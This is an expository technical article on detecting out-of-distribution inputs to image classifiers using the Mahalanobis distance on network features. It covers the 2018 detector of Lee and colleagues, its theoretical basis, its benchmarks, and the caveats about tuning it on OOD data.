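# Mahalanobis distance on class-conditional features for out-of-distribution detection

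## Unfamiliar inputs, network features and the Mahalanobis distance

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is recognizing inputs that come from a different distribution than a machine learning model's training data. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID). An image classifier whose ten classes include airplanes, birds and trucks assigns one of those ten labels to every image, even a photograph of a house number or random noise. An OOD detector runs alongside the classifier and flags such images so that the system can withhold the label.

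The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from a cloud of data, in units of the cloud's spread. The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced it in 1936, prompted by the problem of comparing skulls from their measurements. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee and colleagues (2018) applied it to the internal activations of neural networks. Their detector fits one Gaussian distribution per class and scores a new input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. The detector is post-hoc, meaning it works on a trained network without changing its weights.

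### Confident answers to unfamiliar inputs

A classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and its last step, the softmax, turns these logits into probabilities. The softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Logits of 2, 0 and 0 give the first class a probability of 79%, and logits of 4, 0 and 0 give it 96%. Adding 100 to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. The probabilities always sum to one over the known classes, so the softmax can't assign any probability to "none of these". *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "closed-set assumption" for the underlying premise that test data come from the same distribution as training data.

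The exponential function makes matters worse because small changes in the logits can produce large changes in the probabilities. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its predictions had an average confidence of 91%.

Softmax confidence can also be high on unfamiliar inputs for a geometric reason. It depends on which side of the boundary between classes an input falls and how far from that boundary, not on whether any training data lie nearby. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a consequence of this for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common component that passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with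 zero. If almost any input is multiplied by a growing factor α, the network's top probability approaches 100%, on the weak condition that no two classes share the same linear function within a region. These regions are convex and flat-sided, and the network divides the input space into finitely many of them. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the scaled input eventually enters one and stays there, and from then on the gap between the largest logit and the others grows in proportion to α.

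Pixel values have limits, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues also ran experiments. Their classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, averaged 95% top-class confidence on CIFAR-10 test images, 80% on house numbers and 82.5% on smoothed noise. They then scaled up uniform noise until confidence reached 99.9%, which took a median factor of about 8, and brought the pixel values back into the valid range. Confidence stayed above 95% for 99.9% of these images. Those networks date from 2018, and many newer image models use other activation functions, but Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, still cite confident errors on OOD inputs as the reason for building detectors.

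### What a detector has to do

A detector should reject OOD inputs and let ID inputs pass. Depending on the application, rejection can mean requesting human intervention, moving to a safe state or making no prediction (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023, *In or Out?*). Letting ID inputs pass matters just as much, because a detector that rejects everything is useless even though it never misses an OOD input.

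Most detectors consist of a scoring function and a threshold. If larger scores mean less familiar inputs, the detector rejects inputs that score above the threshold. The classifier handles the accepted inputs as it would without the detector. Some papers negate the score and call it a confidence score, so the detector rejects low scores instead of high ones, but its decisions are the same.

Some researchers change the training procedure instead. Müller and Hein explain that post-hoc detectors are more common in practice because few users can repeat the training of the best models. On many tasks, the best results come from models pretrained on very large datasets, some of which are not public.

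### Features, means and covariances

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers from the layer before and produces a new list, its activations. The activations for a given input are that input's feature vector at that layer. Many detectors use the penultimate layer, the last one before the logits. In SwinV2-B, an image model that Müller and Hein examine, this vector has 1,024 entries. A final linear step multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights and adds one constant per class to produce the logits.

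That final step can lose information. A ten-class network with several hundred features reduces them to ten weighted sums, the logits. If two feature vectors differ only in ways that leave the logits unchanged, the network assigns them the same confidence. A detector that uses the features directly can still distinguish them.

The feature vectors of the training set form a cloud of points in a space with one dimension per feature. The mean, μ, is the center of the cloud, and the covariance matrix, Σ, describes its shape. The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances of the individual features, and each off-diagonal entry measures how much two features vary together. To estimate Σ, one subtracts the mean from every feature vector, multiplies the entries of the result in all possible pairs, and averages these products over the training set.

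A multivariate Gaussian is the bell curve extended to many dimensions. Its mean and covariance matrix determine it completely. The density is highest at the mean and falls off away from it. Points of equal density form ellipsoids around the mean, which are longest in the directions where the data vary most.

### The distance and its eigen-directions

The squared Mahalanobis distance of a feature vector z from such a cloud is

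D²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix and ᵀ marks a column of numbers laid out as a row. With a single feature, the formula gives the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. Under a Gaussian, the density at z is proportional to exp(−D²/2), so a larger distance always means a lower density.

If two uncorrelated features have mean zero and variances 4 and 0.04, the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean is 3²/4 = 2.25 for the point (3, 0) and 1²/0.04 = 25 for the point (0, 1). The second point is closer to the mean in Euclidean distance, at 1 against 3, but the Gaussian density there is about 87,000 times lower than at the first.

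Features of real networks are correlated, and then the axes of the ellipsoids no longer line up with single features. The axes are the eigenvectors of Σ, or eigen-directions, and the eigenvalue λ of each is the variance of the features along it. The inverse matrix has the same eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 1/λ. If p₁ is the projection of z − μ onto the first eigen-direction, p₂ the projection onto the second, and so on, the distance becomes a sum with one term per dimension:

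D²(z) = p₁²/λ₁ + p₂²/λ₂ + p₃²/λ₃ + …

Tilting the cloud from the example by 45 degrees makes the two features correlated. Each now has variance 2.02, and their covariance is 1.98. The eigenvalues are still 4, along the direction in which both features rise together, and 0.04, along the direction in which one rises as the other falls. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, and each of their coordinates is within one standard deviation of the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 0.5 and 50. The second point is unusual only in its combination of values, so checking one feature at a time would miss it.

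Each term is divided by an eigenvalue, so directions with low variance get large weights. In the example, a step along the narrow direction counts a hundred times as much as an equal step along the wide one. If the data are Gaussian, every term averages one, whatever the variance of its direction, and a typical training point in 1,024 dimensions has a squared distance of around 1,024. An OOD input stands out when its features deviate in directions where the training features barely vary. This weighting also makes the distance sensitive to errors in the small eigenvalues. If the estimate were 0.01 instead of 0.04, the point (0, 1) in the first example would score 100 instead of 25.

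### Near-OOD, far-OOD and the datasets

How hard detection is depends heavily on what the unfamiliar inputs look like. Near-OOD inputs resemble the training classes in meaning and style, and far-OOD inputs plainly do not. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) gives as a near case a CIFAR-10 classifier that receives CIFAR-100 images, and as a far case a digit classifier that receives CIFAR-10 photographs. Five image datasets recur in research on the Mahalanobis distance:

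- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, small color photographs in ten classes.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number of images, spread over 100 classes.
- SVHN consists of house numbers from street-view photographs.
- ImageNet, in its common 1,000-class version (ImageNet-1K), has about 1.2 million training photographs.
- NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") has 5,879 images in 64 classes, none of which shows an object from the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

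Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO by hand because older test sets for ImageNet contained many ID images. In a random sample of 400 images from Places, a popular test set, they found that 59.5% of the clear cases showed an object from an ImageNet class. Correctly accepting such an image counts as an error, which lowers the scores of better detectors more.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set out standard pairings of training data and test sets, which *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses for its CIFAR tests. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 is near-OOD and SVHN is far-OOD. For an ImageNet classifier, NINCO is near-OOD. Similarity of meaning is hard to judge across ImageNet's 1,000 diverse classes, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet test sets into near-OOD and far-OOD by how badly existing detectors did on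 them. The near-OOD label for ImageNet therefore partly reflects how hard a test set was for those detectors.

The labels can also change with the measure of similarity. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) measured distances between datasets with CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and sorted the datasets into near, mid and far groups. SVHN fell in the mid group for CIFAR classifiers.

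### Measuring a detector

The two most common metrics in the literature are AUROC and FPR at 95% TPR. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input is scored as more unfamiliar than a random ID input. Chance is 50% and perfect separation is 100%. The FPR at 95% TPR (false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%) is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

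Suppose 20 ID inputs have the scores 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and five OOD inputs have the scores 10.5, 18.5, 22, 25 and 30. The OOD input at 10.5 scores above ten ID inputs, the one at 18.5 above eighteen, and the other three above all twenty. The OOD input therefore has the higher score in 88 of the 100 possible pairs of one ID and one OOD input, so the AUROC is 88%. To accept 95% of ID inputs, the threshold must lie just above 19. Two of the five OOD inputs fall below it, so the FPR is 40%. If the score of 18.5 rose to 19.5, the AUROC would rise only to 89%, but the FPR would fall to 20%. The two measures can rank detectors differently because the FPR depends on scores near one threshold.

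Older papers, including the one by Lee and colleagues, often report the true negative rate (TNR) at 95% TPR instead. This is the share of OOD inputs that the detector rejects, or 100% minus the FPR, which is 60% in the example before the change. Both measures treat ID inputs as the positive class. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their "FPR at 95%" is the share of ID inputs wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the original example, the detector would have to catch all five OOD inputs and would wrongly reject ten ID inputs, giving an FPR of 50%. The AUROC is the same whichever class is treated as positive, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out.

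### The softmax baseline and ODIN

The softmax-confidence baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel scores an input by its largest softmax probability and rejects it when that probability is low. It works better than the examples of overconfidence suggest, because OOD inputs still tend to get lower confidence than ID inputs. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and photographs of scenes as OOD data, the baseline's AUROC was 95%.

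Liang, Li and Srikant presented ODIN in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017). ODIN divides the logits by a constant called the temperature and slightly changes each input's pixels in the direction that raises its top probability. This change tends to affect ID inputs more strongly than OOD inputs. On one CIFAR-10 network, with crops from Tiny ImageNet as OOD data, ODIN cut the FPR at 95% TPR from the baseline's 34.7% to 4.3%, after tuning on 1,000 held-out images from the OOD dataset.

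Lee and colleagues compared the baseline and ODIN on a CIFAR-10 classifier with SVHN as the OOD data. The baseline had a TNR of 32.47% (an FPR of 67.53%), and ODIN had a TNR of 86.55% (an FPR of 13.45%). Both methods still compute their scores from the softmax output. Hein and colleagues note that temperature scaling cannot detect the far-away inputs in their theorem, because at any temperature a large enough α brings the confidence back to nearly 100%.

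## The 2018 detector: from a softmax classifier to class Gaussians

Lee and colleagues' detector computes the Mahalanobis distance with a separate mean for each class, instead of a single mean, and one covariance matrix shared by all classes. Their argument starts from a textbook result about Gaussian classes and the softmax, which is correct but does not fully justify the detector.

### Fitting the Gaussians and scoring an input

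Let z_i be the penultimate-layer feature vector of training input i, N the number of training inputs and N_c the number in class c. The class means and the shared covariance are

μ_c = (1/N_c) × the sum of z_i over all inputs i in class c,

Σ = (1/N) × the sum of (z_i − μ_c)(z_i − μ_c)ᵀ over all inputs i, where c is the class of input i.

The Mahalanobis score of a new input with feature vector z is the squared distance to the nearest class mean:

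M(z) = the minimum over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

Lee and colleagues use the negated form of this score.

Subtracting each input's own class mean keeps the gaps between classes out of the covariance. Suppose a feature has the values 1 and 3 in one class and 11 and 13 in another. The class means are 2 and 12, every value lies one unit from its class mean, and the shared variance is 1. A new input at 7 has a squared distance of 25 from both class means. A single Gaussian fitted to all four values would have its mean at 7, so the same input would have a distance of zero.

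In practice the procedure has five steps:

1. Run the training set through the network and record the penultimate features.
2. Average the features of each class to get the class means.
3. Subtract from every feature vector its class mean, compute the covariance matrix of the results and invert it.
4. Run the new input through the network once, which yields both the logits and the feature vector z.
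5. Compute the distance from z to every class mean, keep the smallest and compare it with the threshold.

None of these steps uses gradient descent, and the detector no longer needs the training images after step 3. For CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues used ResNet-34, an image network with 34 layers and 512 features in its penultimate layer. The ten class means contain 5,120 numbers and the inverse covariance contains 262,144, so together they take up about a megabyte at four bytes per number.

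The cost per input is also small. A direct computation takes about 512² multiplications per class, or 2.6 million for ten classes. Expanding the square is cheaper:

(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) = zᵀΣ⁻¹z − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c.

The term zᵀΣ⁻¹z is the same for every class, so it needs computing only once per input. If the vectors Σ⁻¹μ_c are precomputed, the middle term takes 512 multiplications per class, and the last term is a constant for each class. The total falls to about 268,000 multiplications, which is small compared with running the network. For SwinV2-B, with 1,024 features and the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the total would be about two million.

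Lee and colleagues also classified inputs by the nearest class mean. To add a new class, they computed its mean and updated the shared covariance, without retraining the network.

### From Gaussian classes to a softmax

A softmax classifier models the class probabilities directly, whereas a generative classifier models the distribution of each class's features and derives the class probabilities with Bayes' rule. If the features of every class are Gaussian and all classes share one covariance matrix, the generative classifier is called linear discriminant analysis (LDA).

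Let q_c be the share of inputs that belong to class c. Bayes' rule gives

P(c | z) = q_c p(z | c) / (the sum of q_k p(z | k) over all classes k).

Under LDA the density of class c is p(z | c) = K exp(−D_c²(z)/2), where D_c²(z) is the squared Mahalanobis distance to μ_c. The constant K depends only on Σ and the number of features. It is therefore the same for all classes and cancels. In the expanded square, zᵀΣ⁻¹z is also the same for all classes, so the factor exp(−zᵀΣ⁻¹z/2) cancels too. What remains is

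P(c | z) = exp(w_cᵀz + b_c) / (the sum of exp(w_kᵀz + b_k) over all classes k),

with weights w_c = Σ⁻¹μ_c and bias b_c = −½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log q_c.

This has exactly the form of a network's last linear step followed by the softmax.

The LDA model also assigns every feature vector a density, which can't be recovered from the softmax probabilities. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2021) illustrates this with a single feature z and two equally common classes, with means 2 and −2 and variance 1. The formulas give weights of 2 and −2 and equal biases, so the probability of the class with mean 2 is 1/(1 + e^(−4z)). This probability is 99.97% at z = 2 and even closer to 100% at z = 6, although the density at z = 6 is about 3,000 times lower. The Mahalanobis score rises from 0 to 16 between the two points. At z = 0, midway between the classes,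 softmax confidence is only 50% and the Mahalanobis score is 4, so z = 0 is more anomalous than z = 6 by softmax confidence but less anomalous by the Mahalanobis score.

Under this model, the density of a feature vector is the sum of contributions from all classes, but the Mahalanobis score uses only the largest. Morteza and Li tested a score that uses the full sum, and it performed almost identically. Averaged over six OOD datasets, the AUROC was 93.23% for the sum and 93.24% for the nearest class on a CIFAR-10 network, and 82.67% and 82.70% on a CIFAR-100 network. Contributions shrink exponentially with squared distance, so the nearest class usually accounts for most of the sum.

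### Why a softmax does not imply Gaussians

The derivation starts with Gaussian classes and arrives at a softmax. The detector relies on the converse, because it starts with a softmax network and treats the features as Gaussian. Lee and colleagues claimed only that the features of a trained softmax classifier "might also follow" class-conditional Gaussians.

The step doesn't follow logically, because if one multiplies every term q_c p(z | c) in Bayes' rule by the same positive function h(z), h(z) cancels and the class probabilities don't change. The overall density of the features can therefore be almost anything. One can pick any density p(z), split it among the classes in the proportions P(c | z), and get class densities that reproduce the softmax exactly.

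This is the difference between LDA and logistic regression, the classical counterpart of a softmax layer. Penn State's course page *Connection between LDA and logistic regression* explains that LDA specifies the joint distribution of features and classes, while logistic regression specifies only the class probabilities given the features and assumes nothing about the distribution of the features.

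Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *ConjNorm*, work with a wide family of alternatives, the exponential family, which includes Gaussian and gamma distributions. Its class densities have the form

p(z | c) = exp(η_cᵀz − ψ(η_c) − g(z)),

where η_c is a vector of parameters for class c, ψ(η_c) makes the density sum to one, and g(z) does not depend on the class. Bayes' rule turns any such set of densities into a softmax with weights η_c and biases −ψ(η_c) + log q_c, and g(z) cancels. For Gaussians with a shared covariance, g(z) is ½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z plus a constant. The softmax thus carries no information about the one term that makes the Mahalanobis distance grow as z moves far away from all the classes. Peng and colleagues conclude that nothing guarantees the distributions assumed by earlier detectors in practice, and their own method searches for a suitable member of the family on each dataset.

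The same softmax can also fit features that are not Gaussian. In the two-class example, suppose the softmax weights are still 2 and −2, but the feature spreads evenly between −10 and 10. Each class then fills a flat block about ten units long. The density at z = 6 is now the same as at z = 2, whereas under the Gaussians it was 3,000 times lower. Fitting Gaussians to the two blocks gives means near 5 and −5 and a shared variance of about 8.4. From these, the LDA formula yields weights of about 0.6 and −0.6, not the softmax's 2 and −2. Classifying by nearest class mean still gives every input the same label as the softmax, because both switch classes at zero.

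The fitted distance would still be somewhat useful in this example, because an input at z = 15 scores about 12 and no training input scores much above 3. But the failed inference removes a reason to expect the detector to work, so whether it does has to be tested empirically.

### What matching accuracy can show

Lee and colleagues' main evidence for Gaussian features was that classifying test images by the nearest class mean in Mahalanobis distance matched the accuracy of the network's own softmax on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Their ResNet's softmax accuracies were 93.67%, 78.34% and 96.68%. They found the match interesting because generative classifiers trained from scratch usually do much worse than softmax classifiers. They also used t-SNE to plot CIFAR-10 features in two dimensions, and the ten classes formed separate clusters. The plot can't settle whether the clusters are Gaussian,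 because t-SNE is designed to keep neighboring points together and distorts the shapes of clusters.

Accuracy depends only on which class scores highest for each input, so it is a weak test of whether the fitted densities are correct, as the flat blocks show. The Penn State page also reports a simulation in which each of two classes is a mixture of two Gaussians, so neither class is itself Gaussian. LDA misclassified 23.15% of the test data, logistic regression 22.05%, and the best possible classifier 17.65%. LDA's error rate was only about one point higher than logistic regression's, even though its assumption of Gaussian classes was false.

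In *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection*, Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues (2019) fitted three density models to features from the last block of a CIFAR-10 ResNet: Gaussians with a shared covariance, Gaussians with a separate covariance for each class, and mixtures of several Gaussians per class. As classifiers, they were 89.9%, 90.5% and 90.2% accurate, compared with 89.09% for the softmax. If all three models match the softmax, the match isn't evidence for any one of them over the others.

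The match also has an explanation that does not assume Gaussians. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three types of network on seven image datasets well past zero training error. As training continued, the feature vectors of each class contracted toward their mean, and the network's decisions came to agree with the nearest class mean, a pattern they named neural collapse. They measured nearness by Euclidean distance, so the finding does not carry over exactly to Mahalanobis distance. But it suggests that long training with a softmax loss by itself pushes a network toward nearest-mean decisions, whatever the shape of the remaining scatter around each mean.

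### One covariance for all classes

Apart from the derivation, sharing the covariance has the practical advantage that classes with few images don't each need their own matrix. A covariance matrix for 512 features has 131,328 distinct entries, and CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. The deviations of 500 vectors from their mean span at most 499 dimensions, so a matrix estimated from one class would have zero variance in at least 13 of the 512 directions and no inverse. Pooling the deviations of all 100 classes gives 50,000 vectors for a single matrix. Ahuja and colleagues list this among the benefits of sharing, and *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) uses one matrix because small classes cause numerical problems.

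Sharing one covariance matrix across classes also simplifies the score. If each class had its own matrix Σ_c, its log density would include the term −½ log det Σ_c, which is larger for compact classes than for spread-out ones, so comparing classes would require this term as well as the distance. With a shared matrix, the term is the same for every class, and the Mahalanobis distance is enough.

The detector assumes that all classes scatter around their means with the same size, shape and orientation. Suppose two equally common classes have variances 1 and 9 along some feature, which gives a shared variance of 5. An input 4 units from the mean of the compact class is four of that class's standard deviations away, but its squared distance under the shared variance is only 3.2. An input 6 units from the mean of the broad class is only two of that class's standard deviations away, but its squared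 distance is 7.2. The detector would therefore reject the second input before the first, even though the second is more typical of its class.

Ahuja and colleagues were early to object that training a softmax classifier does not make the class covariances equal. When they trained a small network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and plotted its two outputs, the two classes formed clusters with clearly different shapes. On the last block of the CIFAR-10 ResNet, with SVHN as OOD data, the AUROC rose from 90.0% with a shared covariance to 93.1% with separate covariances and 94.2% with mixtures. On a DenseNet, another type of image network, the shared covariance did slightly better, with 77.2% compared with 75.2% for separate covariances and 76.7% for mixtures. Before fitting any of these models, they dropped the lowest-variance eigen-directions, which together hold 0.5% of the variance.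 The Mahalanobis distance gives those directions the largest weights, so their shared-covariance results may differ from those of the original detector.

### Features that spread outward

*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) credits Ahuja and colleagues with the objection and gives a geometric reason for it. A softmax classifier scores each class c by the inner product w_cᵀz, where z is the feature vector. Ignoring biases, the direction of z determines the predicted class, and its length only scales the gaps between the logits. For a correctly classified training image, a longer vector in the same direction means higher confidence and a lower training loss. Features of one class can therefore vary a lot in length but point in roughly the same direction, so the classes spread out from the origin like rays.

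Kamoi and Kobayashi trained a network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with a two-dimensional final feature space so that they could plot the features. In their plot the classes spread in different directions, so the ovals of equal Mahalanobis distance, which have the same shape for every class, fit them poorly.

Averaging the class covariances can remove the narrow directions that distinguish the Mahalanobis distance from the Euclidean one. Suppose class A has variance 4 horizontally and 0.04 vertically, and an equally large class B has the two variances exchanged. The shared covariance then has variance 2.02 in both directions, so its contours of equal distance are circles instead of ovals. A point one unit above the mean of A has a squared distance of 25 under A's own covariance but only about 0.5 under the shared one.

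With two features and ten classes, at least one class is spread out in almost every direction. A space of 512 features has many more independent directions than there are classes, so every class could still be narrow in most of them. Kamoi and Kobayashi took the poor fit in two dimensions as a sign that the detector's success must depend on something specific to high-dimensional features, and they looked for it in the directions that matter little for classification.

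### The plain score against softmax confidence

Lee and colleagues tested the basic form of the score on their CIFAR-10 ResNet, with SVHN as OOD data. This form used only the penultimate layer and left the input images unchanged.

| Detector | AUROC | TNR at 95% TPR | FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 89.88% | 32.47% | 67.53% |
| Mahalanobis score, basic form | 93.92% | 54.51% | 45.49% |
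| ODIN | 96.65% | 86.55% | 13.45% |

The basic score rejected over half of the SVHN house numbers, while softmax confidence rejected about a third. In a separate comparison with Tiny ImageNet as OOD data, the basic score also did better than the Euclidean distance to the class means, so the covariance matrix adds useful information beyond the means. But it was well behind ODIN on SVHN, and Lee and colleagues beat ODIN there only by perturbing the input, combining several layers or both.

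The lead over softmax confidence was measured on only one network and one far-OOD dataset. In Morteza and Li's test on six OOD datasets, the summed version also did better, with an AUROC of 82.67% on CIFAR-100 against 75.53% for softmax confidence. The broader benchmark of Zhang and colleagues was less favorable. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 84.20% on near-OOD and 89.72% on far-OOD data, while a detector based on distance to nearby training examples reached 90.64% and 92.96%. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 74.25% on far-OOD data and 55.44% on near-OOD data, the latter not far above chance.

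New detectors still build on the 2018 model. *MahaVar* (2026) starts with the same class means and shared covariance matrix, then uses the variance of an input's distances to the different classes.

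## Input perturbation, layer averaging and outlier tuning in the 2018 detector

Lee and colleagues added two techniques to the plain score to outperform ODIN. They slightly changed the pixels of each test image before scoring it, and they combined the scores of several layers. They tuned both techniques using images from the same OOD dataset on which they then tested the detector. Without those images, the detector often lost much of its advantage.

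### The full algorithm

The full detector fits Gaussians at several depths of the network, using features from the end of every block, a group of layers that repeats throughout a ResNet or DenseNet. At these depths each feature is a grid of activations, one for each position in the image, which Lee and colleagues averaged to get one number per feature. They then computed the class means and the shared covariance with the same formulas as at the penultimate layer.

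For a new image, the detector goes through four steps at each of these layers:

1. Compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean and find the nearest class.
2. Compute the gradient of the distance to that class, which gives the rate at which the distance changes as each pixel value rises.
3. Move every pixel value by the same small amount ε, the step size, in whichever direction lowers the distance.
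4. Run the changed image through the network as far as this layer and take its distance to the nearest class mean as the layer's score. The nearest class can differ from the one in step 1.

The detector then adds up the layer scores M₁, M₂ and so on, each multiplied by a weight α. The weights come from a logistic regression, which models the probability that an image is OOD as

P(OOD) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + α₁M₁ + α₂M₂ + …)))

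and fits b and the weights to example images labeled ID or OOD.

The detector uses more than one layer because scores from earlier layers of a CIFAR-10 DenseNet often separated ID from OOD images better than the final features did. This was true for Tiny ImageNet and for LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. Lee and colleagues expected the weighting to guard against unhelpful layers, because the regression can give them weights close to zero.

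The plain score needs one forward pass through the network. The full algorithm adds a backward pass and another forward pass for each layer it uses, because it perturbs the image separately for each layer, using that layer's gradient.

### What the pixel step does to the score

Let D²(x) be the squared distance from the features of image x to the nearest class mean, and let g_j be its gradient with respect to pixel value j. The changed image is

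x̂ = x − ε sign(g),

where sign(g) replaces each gradient entry with +1 or −1 (or 0 if the entry is zero). For a small step, the change in the distance is approximately the sum of each pixel's change times its gradient entry. A number multiplied by its own sign is its absolute value, so

D²(x̂) ≈ D²(x) − ε × (the sum of |g_j| over all pixel values j).

A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values. If the gradient entries average 2 in absolute value, a step of 0.001 lowers the score by about 6.

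The step lowers the score of every image, ID or OOD. As long as the approximation holds, the step widens the gap between the two groups only if ID images have larger gradients. Liang and colleagues derived the same expansion for ODIN's softmax score and found that CIFAR-10 images tended to have larger gradients than most of the OOD images they tested, which explains why ODIN's pixel step affects ID images more.

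Kamoi and Kobayashi found that, on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the input perturbation moved the penultimate features of SVHN images further than those of CIFAR-10 images, and that a small perturbation lowered the Mahalanobis distances of the SVHN images more. By the first-order argument, this should have made detection worse.

The formula for the gradient suggests why OOD images might react more strongly. By the chain rule,

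g = 2 Jᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

where the matrix J contains the derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. If two images have the same J and lie in the same direction from the class mean, but one is twice as far away, its gradient is twice as large. A squared distance is steepest where it is already large, so high-scoring images will tend to have large gradients unless differences in J cancel the effect.

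The perturbation nevertheless improved detection on this pair, because the best step was too large for the first-order approximation to hold. If the network were exactly linear around an image, the squared distance would be quadratic in the step size, falling to a minimum and then rising. Suppose an ID image scores 10 − 2t + 0.5t² and an OOD image scores 14 − 6t + 3t², where t is the step size in arbitrary units. The gap between them shrinks from 4 at t = 0 to 2.5 at t = 1, where the scores are 8.5 and 11. It then grows to 6 at t = 2, where they are 8 and 14, and to 14.5 at t = 3, where they are 8.5 and 23. By then the OOD score has overshot its minimum, while the ID score is still below its starting value.

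Kamoi and Kobayashi measured this pattern on the real network. At a step size of 0.01, the average distance of CIFAR-10 images was still lower than without the step, but that of SVHN images was far higher. The AUROC of the detector using all layers rose from 98.37% to 99.14%. On other networks and datasets, the step did not always help. It brought no improvement where it moved the ID features more than the OOD features, although the first-order argument predicts a gain there. The benefit depends on how ID and OOD images respond to a particular step size, which seems hard to find without looking at OOD images.

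### How much each technique added

Lee and colleagues tested the two techniques separately and together on their CIFAR-10 ResNet, with SVHN as OOD data.

| Detector | TNR at 95% TPR | FPR at 95% TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, plain | 54.51% | 45.49% | 93.92% |
| Mahalanobis, pixel step only | 92.26% | 7.74% | 98.30% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers only | 91.45% | 8.55% | 98.37% |
| Mahalanobis, both | 96.42% | 3.58% | 99.14% |
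| ODIN | 86.55% | 13.45% | 96.65% |

Each technique alone cut the share of SVHN images accepted by a factor of more than five. Adding the second to the first only roughly halved the remaining share, so the two seem to reject many of the same images.

The plain detector has no settings that depend on OOD images, whereas the other three Mahalanobis rows and the ODIN row come from detectors tuned on SVHN images. The table therefore can't separate the effect of the techniques from the effect of tuning on SVHN.

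### Tuning on the dataset under test

For each pair of ID and OOD datasets, Lee and colleagues excluded 1,000 images per dataset from the test. They used these 2,000 images to choose the step size from eleven values between 0 and 0.2 and to fit the layer weights. Liang and colleagues had tuned ODIN in a similar way, so comparing the two methods was fair in that respect.

The detector tested on SVHN differed from the one tested on LSUN, because each was in part a supervised classifier, trained on layer scores to tell one ID dataset from one OOD dataset. Under these conditions, the full detector beat ODIN on all 18 combinations of network, ID data and OOD data. However, someone who deploys a classifier usually doesn't have 1,000 examples of the OOD inputs it will encounter with which to train such a detector.

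Lee and colleagues recognized the problem and repeated the tuning with adversarial images instead of OOD images. Adversarial images are ID images with small changes designed to make the network misclassify them. The table gives the TNR at 95% TPR for their ResNets under both kinds of tuning.

| ID data | OOD data | Mahalanobis, OOD tuning | Mahalanobis, adversarial tuning | ODIN, OOD tuning | ODIN, adversarial tuning |
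|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.4% | 75.8% | 86.6% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 97.1% | 95.5% | 72.5% | 69.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 98.9% | 98.1% | 73.8% | 70.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 91.9% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 90.9% | 70.3% | 49.2% | 33.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 90.9% | 56.6% | 45.6% | 31.6% |

The losses varied widely. The CIFAR-10 ResNet lost almost nothing on Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, while the CIFAR-100 ResNet lost 50 points on SVHN and 34 on LSUN. On the DenseNets, the only large drop was for CIFAR-100 against SVHN, from 82.5% to 62.2%. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the pair in the ablation, the plain ResNet detector had a TNR of 54.5%. Adversarial tuning kept about half of the improvement over that figure, and the rest required tuning on SVHN images.

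Lee and colleagues replied to this concern that their method still beat ODIN, and it did so on all 18 combinations when both methods used adversarial tuning. They also made the stronger claim that their detector with adversarial tuning outperformed ODIN with OOD tuning. By TNR, this is true of 15 of the 18 combinations. The three exceptions all have SVHN as the OOD data, and the widest gap is on the CIFAR-100 ResNet, where their detector reached 41.9% and ODIN reached 62.7%.

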